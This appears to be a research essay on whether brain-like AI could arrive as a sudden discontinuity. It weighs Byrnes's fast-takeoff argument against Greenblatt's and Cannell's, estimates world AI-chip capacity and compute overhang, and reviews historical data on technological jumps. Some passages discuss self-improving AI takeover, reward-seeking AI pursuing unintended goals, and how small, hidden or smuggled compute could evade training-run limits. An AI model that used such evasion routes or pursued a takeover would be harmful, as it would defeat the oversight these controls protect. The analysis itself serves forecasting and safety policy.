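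Greenblatt puts about a 3% chance on the extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gives higher odds to smaller jumps. He puts about a 10% chance on a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% on one happening at some point before extreme superintelligence. Two years of overall progress is perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. Better algorithms alone, improving at 3× a year, would take about five and a half years to produce that increase, so a jump of that size could still fall short of a discontinuity.

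### If the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience, deep learning and graphics-chip programming, doubts that a much better algorithm exists. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection for efficient information processing has produced similar solutions in separate lines of animals. AI researchers then arrived at the same solutions with neural networks that learn an approximate model of the world from evidence. A sudden gain of many orders of magnitude would need a radically different design that neither evolution nor researchers had found. It would also have to run well on chips that manufacturers increasingly build for today's methods. Cannell counts every year of smooth progress as further evidence that no such design exists.

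Cannell was answering Yudkowsky, who had claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell argues that computers close to that limit would be too slow, large or exotic for the purpose. This does little to weaken Byrnes's argument, in which AI only has to match the brain's learning algorithm. The brain could be near the limit while AI models are still far from it.

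Cannell's claim that researchers have already found the brain's solutions is a more direct challenge, but it is hard to reconcile with models needing thousands of times as much text as a person takes in. Cannell himself says that large AI systems, including AlphaZero, are no more data-efficient than the brain. He adds that Go is so simple that a small network can predict everything that happens in it, so most of a brain would be wasted on the game. Go's simplicity weakens Byrnes's use of AlphaZero, because a program that can practice millions of times in a perfectly predictable world may pass human level much faster than one that has to learn about people, businesses and laboratories.

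Cannell also expects human-level training to take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP on graphics chips, or 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's guess. He puts a high-end chip at 10^15 FLOP per second. Ten such chips at full speed would need 23 days for Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly the couple of weeks Byrnes suggests. They would need more than three years for 10^24 FLOP, although a thousand chips could do it in 12 days. Memory may be a tighter limit. Cannell estimates that the brain stores about 10 terabytes and a high-end chip holds about 100 gigabytes, so a system with the brain's storage needs would take about a hundred chips. The gaming card is therefore the most doubtful part of the scenario, but needing more hardware would only change who could build the system, and a well-funded start-up still could.

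### The record of language models

Byrnes and Cannell agree that programmers soon get close to the best their hardware allows. Cannell's example is video games, where developers have quickly found out what each new generation of machines can do. He concludes that little is left to discover. Byrnes allows for new paradigms and concludes that developers will get most of the gains from the next one soon after it appears.

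In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he uses LLMs as evidence for this. By his low estimate, improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer add up to less than a factor of ten. He takes this as a sign that the Transformer was near its ceiling early on. He says the argument depends on a big "if" and doesn't consider such analogies strong evidence. He adds that the history of image recognition might point the other way, and Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over AlexNet does look more like a long run of improvements.

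His estimate also leaves out human feedback and reasoning training, which a reader of the post's first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, argued should count as efficiency gains. With these methods, a much smaller model can match a larger one trained only to predict text, and models can do some mathematics and programming that was far out of reach for older flagship models. If these gains are counted, there have been years of large improvements within a single paradigm, and gradualists expect the same of the next one.

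Byrnes believes that the next paradigm will differ from LLMs in two ways that would both speed up its development. One is that it won't get its abilities from training data. Much of the measured progress in LLMs came from better text, and a system that learns from its own experience wouldn't need years of filtering, buying and rewriting documents. But developers would have to build simulated worlds or robots to give it that experience, and decide what to reward, which could also take years.

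Training would also need very little compute, so researchers could test ideas much faster. With runs that cost a few hundred dollars, someone would probably have found the Chinchilla correction within weeks. This is a good argument if the compute guess is right, but if early versions are as inefficient as Greenblatt expects, researchers will have to wait for chips, just as LLM developers do.

### Who is looking

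Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the route to AGI runs through researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results openly. Some of these researchers now have a lot of money. The table combines figures from Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) with a report on the start-up Noeri by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A world model is a system that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action.

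| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | world models that predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel or word | over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver, formerly of DeepMind) | reinforcement learning from experience, without imitating human data | over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | world models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion |
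| Odyssey | world models | $310 million |
| Noeri | models that keep learning after release | $110 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | LLMs combined with explicit symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

Together these companies have raised at least $3.4 billion. Ineffable Intelligence is the closest to what Byrnes describes. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and he wants to build a superintelligence that learns by trial and error rather than from examples of what people do. The company has no product and probably won't have one for some time.

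Most of the others aren't looking for a learner that needs little data. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's world models to GPT-2, and Transformer notes that they will need much more data to improve as LLMs did. The best data would be first-person video of ordinary chores, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. Unreasonable Labs builds on LLMs instead of replacing them. If one of these approaches works, it could well improve gradually.

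Large AI companies are also looking for new ideas. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

This money makes it more likely that someone would notice a promising method and try it early on a large cluster. Both effects favour Greenblatt's picture. But investors have also been willing to fund years of research without a product. AMI Labs raised its billion with no plans for revenue. A developer that doesn't need customers has less reason to release a weak version first, and Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to reach superintelligence before anyone has deployed it.

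Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, warns that AI based on neuroscience might be dangerous. He argues that LLMs absorb roughly normal human values from their training text, while a system that learns only from rewards may pursue those rewards in ways nobody intended. Byrnes has the same worry, and hopes that researchers don't succeed in building such a system until someone knows how to make it safe.

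### Byrnes's view in 2026

In mid-2025 Byrnes expected the new paradigm to take "probably 5 to 25 years". The low end overlaps with Alexander's estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* of a 25% chance within three to five years. One reader saw no good reason to expect it so soon if LLMs stalled, since neuroscientists have long been trying to understand the brain. Greenblatt pointed to the falling price of experiments. In 2025, a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime of compute by his estimate, cost about $200,000, and he expected that to fall to $30,000 within five years. Even so, he gave AGI only about a 20% chance in the next decade if LLM progress stalled.

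LLMs have improved a great deal since then. By February 2026, Byrnes had stopped saying they would plateau, because a system can keep improving at some things without ever becoming good at others. He conceded that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess earlier. He still thought they would never match people at building new ideas on top of other new ideas over months and years.

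He still argues for a sudden jump. After finishing his study of LLM progress, he returned to the exchange with Greenblatt and wrote that he stood by the original essay. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* itself, writing that the common story of a long series of improvements to LLMs is somewhat misleading, and that it is partly true only because LLMs depend on data and compute in a way that brain-like AGI wouldn't.

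### What could be tested beforehand

The claim that LLMs will never become AGI is the easiest to test. If a system built on an LLM founded a company and grew it to a billion dollars a year without human help, Byrnes would be wrong by his own standard. Fully automated AI research would also count heavily against him. Greenblatt gave about a 65% chance that LLMs would be the main route to that automation, assuming AGI arrives before 2035. It would be harder to recognise that LLMs had failed, because there will always be a larger model to try.

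Developers could also test the claim about imitation now by giving human examples to some agents that learn by trial and error and not to others. They could then compare how soon each group does something useful and how capable it eventually becomes. If the examples helped early and did no harm later, companies would have strong reason to build the mixed systems that Greenblatt expects. Results from simple games would be weak evidence, for the reasons Cannell gives about Go.

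Small experiments could partly test the compute guess before any system can talk. If a rat's brain already has all the important ideas, a program that learned new tasks as fast as a rat, using correspondingly little compute, would be an early sign that Byrnes is right.

The claim about the cortex is hard to confirm before someone has the decisive insight. The most convincing evidence would be a complete theory that worked when programmed, and anyone who had that theory would already have the insight. Evidence against the claim could come sooner. Neuroscientists might find that different regions learn by quite different rules, which would make a single simple algorithm less likely.

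The figures of 30 person-years and two years are the hardest to check, because both are counted from when a brain-like system first does something impressive. Companies such as Ineffable Intelligence could provide indirect evidence by recording how much research it takes to get a system from beginner to expert level in a new field, and how much more it takes to go beyond that. If going beyond expert level repeatedly took years of work, that would answer Byrnes's challenge before a brain-like system arrived.

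## What existing chips could do with a far more efficient algorithm

New chips take months or years to make, so a better algorithm would at first have to run on existing ones. By mid-2026, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of roughly 31 million H100s (the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024). This total combines two estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies about 12 million by mid-2025, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year.

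Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Its estimates for particular chips could typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total covers only specialised AI chips from five large designers, and some of those chips are still waiting to be installed. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which probably 12 to 16 million were running. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

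A large part of this stock is in a few places. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, account for about 12 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana had about 500,000 at the end of 2025. The largest site is xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. As of May 2026, the company, now part of SpaceX, was aiming for about 1.4 million there.

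### One training run and many copies

Take a cluster of 200,000 H100s, about the size of xAI's first Colossus in early 2025, when *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) surveyed the field. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of the peak. The cluster's useful speed is then

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

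A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the working estimate of the computation a brain does during a human upbringing, would take about 3.5 hours. It would take half an hour on Colossus 2 at its planned size.

The same assumptions give the number of copies that the world's chips could run at the speed of a human brain:

31 million × 10^15 × 0.4 / 10^15 = 12.4 million.

Copies can run around the clock, so 12 million of them would work as many hours as about 50 million full-time employees. Both numbers depend on how much computation it takes to match a brain, and they vary enormously across the range Carlsmith considers plausible.

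| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Computation in an upbringing (FLOP) | Training time on 200,000 H100s | Copies on the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2 minutes | 1.2 billion |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 3.5 hours | 12 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 2 weeks | 120,000 |

Byrnes expects there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. The chips counted here could run that many only if each copy needed less than a tenth of the working figure. He may also be counting gaming cards, which Epoch AI's total leaves out.

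Twelve million is small compared with the number of LLM conversations the same hardware could already run at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open LLM, at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending mainly on how much text each request contains. These chips made up about 40% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. At 35 tokens per second for each user, they could run between 14 million and 570 million conversations at once, but only about 3 million brain-speed copies.

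An algorithm that learned as efficiently as the brain could therefore cost more to run than today's models. Unless it also needed much less than 10^15 FLOP per second, its advantage would have to come from what each copy could do.

### Dividing up a childhood

The 3.5-hour estimate assumes that 200,000 chips can share the work perfectly. LLM developers get fairly close because they have all the training text beforehand. They give different passages to different groups of chips, average the resulting adjustments, and repeat. One H100 at the same efficiency would need 79 years. If only 0.1% of the arithmetic had to run on a single chip while the others waited, that part would take 29 days.

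Training is harder to divide among chips when a system learns by acting, because it has to see what one action does before it can choose the next. To fit 32 years into 3.5 hours, it would have to gain experience 80,000 times faster than a person. Neurons can perform roughly 100 sequential steps per second, or one every 10 milliseconds, so the cluster would have to finish each step in 125 billionths of a second. For comparison, Epoch AI's model of LLM serving includes a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token for communication between chips and other overheads. Each token passes through many layers, so a single step could be much quicker, but 125 billionths of a second across thousands of chips looks infeasible. Physical robots couldn't act that fast either, so the learner would need a very fast simulated world.

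Byrnes's own guess is that a training run would take a couple of weeks on a much smaller set of chips. The algorithm would have to go through the equivalent of a human upbringing about 800 times faster than a person does. A hundred copies could reach that rate if each ran at eight times human speed and they pooled what they learned, but each copy would get only about four months of experience in those two weeks. A hundred four-month-old babies don't know as much as one adult, because people need to learn some things before they can learn others. Copies that shared their knowledge every few minutes might avoid this problem, but nobody can test that without the algorithm.

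If pooling failed completely and a single learner could run only 100 times faster than a person, training would take about four months. Learning in sequence could therefore lengthen training from hours to weeks or months, which is still very short compared with the ten years of progress that define a discontinuity.

### Memory

Memory could limit the number of copies much more than arithmetic speed does. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks holds 72 chips, which at 40% of their 16-bit peak are fast enough to run about 72 copies at brain speed. But the rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, which would fit only one copy at Cannell's figure of 10 terabytes for a brain.

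By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which have room for two copies each. Together they could hold about 69,000 separate brains, although they are fast enough to run 3 million.

LLMs get around this because every user shares the same parameters. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, and a rack can read them once and use them for hundreds of conversations. Each conversation adds only about 280 megabytes of its own data for 8,000 tokens. A brain-like system would change its parameters as it learned. If one copy spent a month learning plumbing and another spent a month on tax law, they would no longer have the same parameters.

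Developers might store only the differences between copies, or let most copies work without learning and update them all together. The second option would give up part of the new AI's expected advantage over an LLM. Cannell's figure of 10 terabytes could also be far too high for an artificial system. Byrnes must expect a much lower figure, since a gaming card has only tens of gigabytes of memory.

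Chips also have to move numbers from memory to the circuits that use them. By Cannell's estimate, a high-end chip can fetch only about 10^12 numbers from memory per second, so it has to use each number about a thousand times to run at full speed. In the brain, a connection typically does a little work when a signal arrives and then is idle until the next one, and Cannell estimates that there are about 10^14 of these events per second in total. A program that had to fetch a number for each event would need about 100 chips to keep up with one brain, even though one chip could do 10^15 FLOP per second.

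This is already a problem for LLMs, which write one token at a time. Epoch AI found that how fast they generate tokens usually depends on memory, and that real systems get only about 30% of the advertised memory speed, compared with 65% of the advertised arithmetic speed.

Newer hardware is better in this respect. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that Li's index also reflects memory and the links between chips. By this measure, one GB300 chip equals eight H200s (the H200 is an improved H100). But when Epoch AI compared the index with a real model, Kimi K3, the chip achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

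### Hardware and code designed for something else

AI chips are fastest at dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies large tables of numbers without skipping the zeros. Brain activity is sparse, meaning that most neurons are silent at any moment. A GPU can sometimes multiply by all the zeros faster than it can find the few nonzero numbers. Cannell suggests that the brain's 10^14 sparse operations per second may be equivalent to 10^16 dense ones.

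If a new algorithm needed 10^16 dense operations per second to imitate one person, the 200,000-chip cluster would take 35 hours to train it, and the world's chips could run about 1.2 million copies. Cannell treats this sort of mismatch as evidence against a much better algorithm existing, but it could also explain why nobody has noticed one, since the first version would run slowly.

Efficient code takes time to write. If the first version used 5% of the chips' peak speed instead of 40%, the 3.5-hour run would take 28 hours. Muon's slow standard code was a milder case of the same problem.

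Running the trained system would need its own engineering. LLM companies have developed many techniques for this. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all together, which raises total output by 1.6× to 2×. A new kind of AI might have no equivalent techniques at first, but its developers could add them over several months, so the number of copies might keep rising long after the first successful run.

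Failed runs would also add to the delay. If experiments and failed runs took ten times as much computation as the final run, roughly as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the 200,000-chip cluster would still finish in about a day and a half. People would probably spend much longer working out why each attempt had failed.

Failed runs would delay a small group more than a large company. If each run took two weeks on ten H100s, a group with only ten would need nearly five months for ten failures in a row. A company with 200,000 H100s could try 20,000 runs of that size at once, so a large cluster would be useful even if no single run needed it.

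### Chips that already have customers

Most AI chips are already in use. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which it divides between research, training and serving around one billion users. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4×. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes developers complaining about usage limits.

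This would hardly delay training. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, or about $1.7 million an hour, for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 could do 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours, so the chip time would cost at most $4 million. Any large AI company could interrupt its other work for that long.

Running millions of copies for months would be harder. Cannell guesses that only about 10% of high-end chips are available to rent at short notice. At present, that would be enough chips for 1.2 million brain-speed copies. An outsider who wanted more would have to persuade the owners, and five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

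If one of those companies had the algorithm, it could reassign its own chips, though it would still have contracts to honour. It might also use the new system to serve its existing customers, which would free up chips only if each copy needed little enough compute. If OpenAI used all its end-of-2025 compute for brain-speed copies, it could give each of its billion users about one minute a day with a copy.

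Cannell also used the limited supply of chips to argue against a very fast takeover by a self-improving AI. When he wrote, he thought the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could do about 10^26 FLOP a day. Today's chips, at 40% efficiency, could do about 10^27 a day, or a thousand human upbringings, so his limit is about ten times weaker. He expected hardware growth to weaken it, but argued that each year without a takeover also leaves people and their existing AI systems better able to compete with a new AI.

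His figure assumes that chips all over the world could train one system together without serious losses. If they couldn't, he thinks the useful total would be 10 to 100 times smaller. Even if it were 100 times smaller, the world's chips could still do about ten upbringings' worth of training a day.

### When software arrives late

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argue in their 2010 paper *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* that if researchers know how to build a human-level AI but computers are barely powerful enough to run it, society would have some years to adjust. The first system might take up one of the world's largest computers and cost more than the people it could replace, and further copies would become affordable only as hardware improved.

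If the hardware is ready long before the software, the result is a compute overhang. Once the software exists, many copies of the AI, or fewer copies running much faster than people, could immediately start work on AI research. The longer the software takes, the more hardware it will have and the more abrupt the change will be.

If the stock kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6× a year, it would be about 120 times larger after a five-year delay, and the 12 million copies would become nearly 1.5 billion. That growth may not last. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and that continuing to grow compute at the recent pace would eventually require much faster economic growth.

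People who expect gradual progress reply that companies will already be using the chips when better software arrives, because each improvement in AI makes existing chips more valuable and leads companies to bid up their price. If a thousandfold gain in efficiency arrives as ten doublings, developers will find uses for each doubling before the next one comes. The final step will then double what the chips can do, and whoever takes it will have to compete for hardware with companies running AI systems that are nearly as good.

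The market in 2026 fits the first half of this reply very well. Chips are scarce and their price has risen, though Shulman and Sandberg's argument might suggest that they would be cheap. But LLMs are also why companies bought so many chips. If a very different algorithm overtook LLMs, it could run on far more hardware than the world would have built without them. A small start-up would have to raise money before it could afford that hardware, but a company that already owned a million chips could switch them to the new system once it saw that the new system was worth more per hour than the old one. Steady progress therefore reduces the overhang only if the new algorithm arrives in steps. If it arrives all at once, progress in LLMs could make the overhang larger.

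### Limits on training compute

Some proposals for controlling AI would limit the size of training runs. MIRI has proposed a treaty with a maximum of 10^24 FLOP, the same as the working figure for a human upbringing. Training a learner as efficient as a person would therefore be legal. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is one-fiftieth of the limit. The limit would stop such a learner only if the brain's computation were towards the top of Carlsmith's range, or if artificial systems needed more computation than the brain does.

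Such a run would also be easy to hide. About 80 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in a year if the algorithm could use them at 40% of their peak. The world's stock would make around 390,000 such clusters. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, enough for about 8,000 clusters. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. He thinks knowing where every giant data centre was and what it was running would help governments only a little.

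A fixed compute limit also allows more capable AI as ordinary algorithms improve. According to Forethought, the MIRI proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP could do what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. For this reason, the proposal would also ban research into better algorithms, though it describes such a ban as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

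Forethought thinks the case for a research ban is weaker if the biggest improvements depend on scale, because many of them would never become worthwhile if training runs were capped. At the slower rate that Forethought derives for small runs, a doubling every 13 months, five years of progress would make 10^24 FLOP equivalent to only about 2.5 × 10^25. Forethought doubts that a plan that let training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms could keep researchers from finding scale-dependent methods, since larger runs make those methods easier to notice. *AI 2040*, for example, proposes such a plan, with the largest runs rising from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035.

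This reasoning applies to the kind of progress LLMs have made so far. If Byrnes is right, the decisive method will work on small machines, and researchers could find it without reaching the compute limit. A ban on research would then be more important than a limit on compute, but much harder to enforce, because it would have to cover people who experiment with toy models and share their code online. Byrnes thinks such a ban is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

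## How often progress has come in jumps

Nobody has yet seen an AI paradigm like the one Byrnes expects, so forecasters often start from how other technologies have improved. How often they find jumps depends on which technologies they look at and how fast each was already improving before the supposed jump.

### A collection of suspected jumps

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, single steps worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers asked friends and strangers for suggestions, offered a reward for good ones, and ran image searches for graphs with sudden rises. They collected around ninety ideas and pursued those that looked promising and had usable data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the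 speed of messages across the Atlantic.

They judged by eye whether the trend was linear or exponential and where it began, then compared each new record with the average rate of progress up to the previous one. They called a jump robust only if it clearly broke an established trend, so a surprising record in a noisy or sparse series didn't qualify.

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Number of jumps |
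|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 88 |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 16 | 20 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 12 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can break several records. The events include the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and an Egyptian pyramid.

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, but a technology picked at random is probably less likely to jump than that. People had suggested most of these trends because they expected to find jumps in them, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Even in this collection, 18 trends had no jump of ten years, including two about AI, the error rate in the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won and the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

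Most of the jumps were in narrow measures. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 4.6 jumps per trend for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, opened in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message about two thousand years ahead of the earlier trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons put the energy per kilogram of explosives about seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but they didn't clearly make explosions cheaper.

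The training compute needed to reach a fixed capability costs money. AI Impacts found no jumps in metrics of overall value that took costs into account, but it had only three such metrics, and they were hard to measure.

### Fifty technologies from an encyclopaedia

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps, read briefly about each, and judged for himself whether it had a discontinuity. He thought 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

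Sempere guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of his 12 plausible big jumps, or 4 in 50 technologies, as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. A researcher from AI Impacts commented that the group had already studied seven of the 12 and confirmed three. The same proportion of all 12 would be about 5 in 50, close to Sempere's guess. The researcher thought the rate for individual technologies was probably lower, since a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies and only one of them has to jump for the category to count.

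Perhaps one technology in ten has a large, robust jump at some point in its history. This rough estimate comes from quick judgements about a short list, but it is a better starting point than 32%.

### Algorithms in textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked at software alone. They listed the problems in 57 computer-science textbooks and used more than 1,137 research papers to trace how the methods for each had improved. This gave 113 families of algorithms, each for a single problem, such as sorting a list. On average, a family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

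The improvements could be enormous. One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within five years researchers had reduced this to n², then to n log n, and finally to n. For a million numbers, the three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of a million, about 50,000 and about 20, or 10^12 altogether. For a thousand numbers, the total reduction was only a factor of a million. Nobody has found a method with a better growth rate since 1982.

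About half the algorithm families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. For problems with a million inputs, the median was 15% a year. These rates are averages over a family's whole history, so they can hide jumps. A family that improved a millionfold in one year, and not at all in the other forty-nine, would average 32% a year. Sherry and Thompson conclude that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, whereas hardware has improved smoothly.

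Sherry and Thompson's definition of an improvement favours jumps, though their choice of algorithm families from textbooks does not. They counted a new algorithm only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Making an old method 30% faster didn't count, so their data leave out the small improvements that might have filled the gaps between the large ones. They also left out methods that give approximate answers, which excludes neural networks.

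Their data aren't easy to combine with AI Impacts' either. AI Impacts needs at least two earlier records to establish a trend, so under its rules the first two algorithms in a family couldn't count as jumps, however large their gains.

In language models, the small changes to the Transformer were like faster versions of an old algorithm. The switch from LSTMs to the Transformer was more like the step from n³ to n², because its benefit grew with the size of the job.

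### Six fields measured year by year

Progress looks smoother when researchers measure working programs. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records of software performance in six fields and tried to separate gains due to better algorithms from those due to faster computers.

| Field | Rate of improvement | Contribution of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year | all of it, since the hardware was fixed |
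| Chess and Go | about 50 Elo rating points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of planning problem) | speed roughly doubled each year | all of it, on modern hardware |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | not separated |

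Overall, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Over periods of a few years, improvement was usually incremental.

Grace chose fields where progress was easy to measure, and progress in those fields may have been unusually fast. She trusts competition results more than histories written afterwards, because people tend to write histories of problems on which there has been a lot of progress. Mixed integer programming, the fastest field in the table, attracted attention partly because it had improved so much.

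The smooth totals also combined very uneven parts. In the logic-puzzle competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, some puzzles took almost as long to solve as they had two years earlier, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. Some new versions of the planning software brought more than five times as much progress as others.

For LLM training, these records seem a better guide than the textbook algorithms, because they measure what a program achieves in practice and include the benefit of tuning. But the report appeared in 2013, just as deep learning was taking over machine learning. It quotes one researcher's view that software for vision and language usually got stuck well below human ability, and another's that errors in transcribing conversation were levelling off at 20% to 50%. By 2017, AI Impacts had added a note to its summary of the report saying that machine learning had since sped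 up, a change that the smooth record up to 2013 had given little sign of.

The report also quotes an email from Yann LeCun, who wrote that AlexNet's victory in 2012 stunned the whole field because its error rate was 15% when everyone else had 25%. He added that the method was old, but the winners had made it run very efficiently on graphics chips and then spent eight months refining it. By AI Impacts' measure, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend. But the contest had been running for just two years, so there was hardly any trend to compare it with.

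### Converting a gain into years

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends as much on the earlier trend as on the invention. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was around 400 years early. But an accelerating curve fits the growth of British warships better, and on that curve it was only 11 or 13 years early. AI Impacts also found seventeen smaller jumps in the warship record, eleven by cargo capacity and six by weight, but none of them remain when measured against the accelerating curve.

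For algorithmic efficiency, the formula for how long a gap takes to close also converts a gain into years of progress.

| Earlier rate | Years of progress in a 1,000-fold gain | Gain needed to equal ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year | 26 | 14× |
| 3× a year | 6.3 | 59,000× |
| 10× a year | 3 | 10 billion× |

An insight that made algorithms a thousand times more efficient would be a clear discontinuity at Byrnes's low estimate of the rate of progress in core learning algorithms, but it would equal only three years of ordinary progress at Epoch AI's figure of 10× a year.

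The ten-year threshold stops being useful at the higher rates of progress. The widest gap considered earlier, from Grok 4 down to the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a human upbringing, is a factor of 50,000. If a single insight closed that gap at once, it would equal 9.8 years of progress at 3× a year, just short of the threshold. A hundred-year jump at that rate would be an absurdly large factor of about 5 × 10^47.

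Spending can hide a jump in the same way. In a discussion of Sempere's post, one reader imagined a secret government project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate training compute had been growing, that ten-thousandfold increase would have put the project slightly under four years ahead.

A thousandfold gain would cut a training run from 200,000 chips to 200, whatever the earlier rate of progress. Counting the gain in years of progress helps judge how badly it would upset people's plans, because a government that expected the same improvement within three years might already have started to prepare. But a country can't write and pass laws a thousand times faster because algorithms have been improving quickly. For the argument between Byrnes and Greenblatt, it is clearer to say how large the gain was and how many months it took.

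### The arrival of reasoning models

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December 2024, as OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says these models brought as big a gain as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

The rise of 12.7 points took six months. How many months of ordinary progress it was worth depends on the period chosen for comparison.

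| Trend | Points a year | Months of progress in 12.7 points | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (March 2023) to June 2024 | 3.4 | 45 | 39 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the period before April 2024 | about 8 | 19 | 13 |
| From December 2024 to September 2026 | 13.3 | 11 | 5 |

The first row starts from GPT-4's score of 125.8, which comes from an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data. Editions can differ by a few tenths of a point, but that would hardly change the result. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it appeared, so a trend that starts with it looks slow. Even against that trend, reasoning models arrived only a little over three years early, about a third of what counts as a discontinuity. Measured against the progress that followed, they arrived five months early.

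AI progress seems to have sped up more than it has jumped. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The index has kept rising at nearly that rate. The speedup may not be entirely due to reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first of them five months after April 2024.

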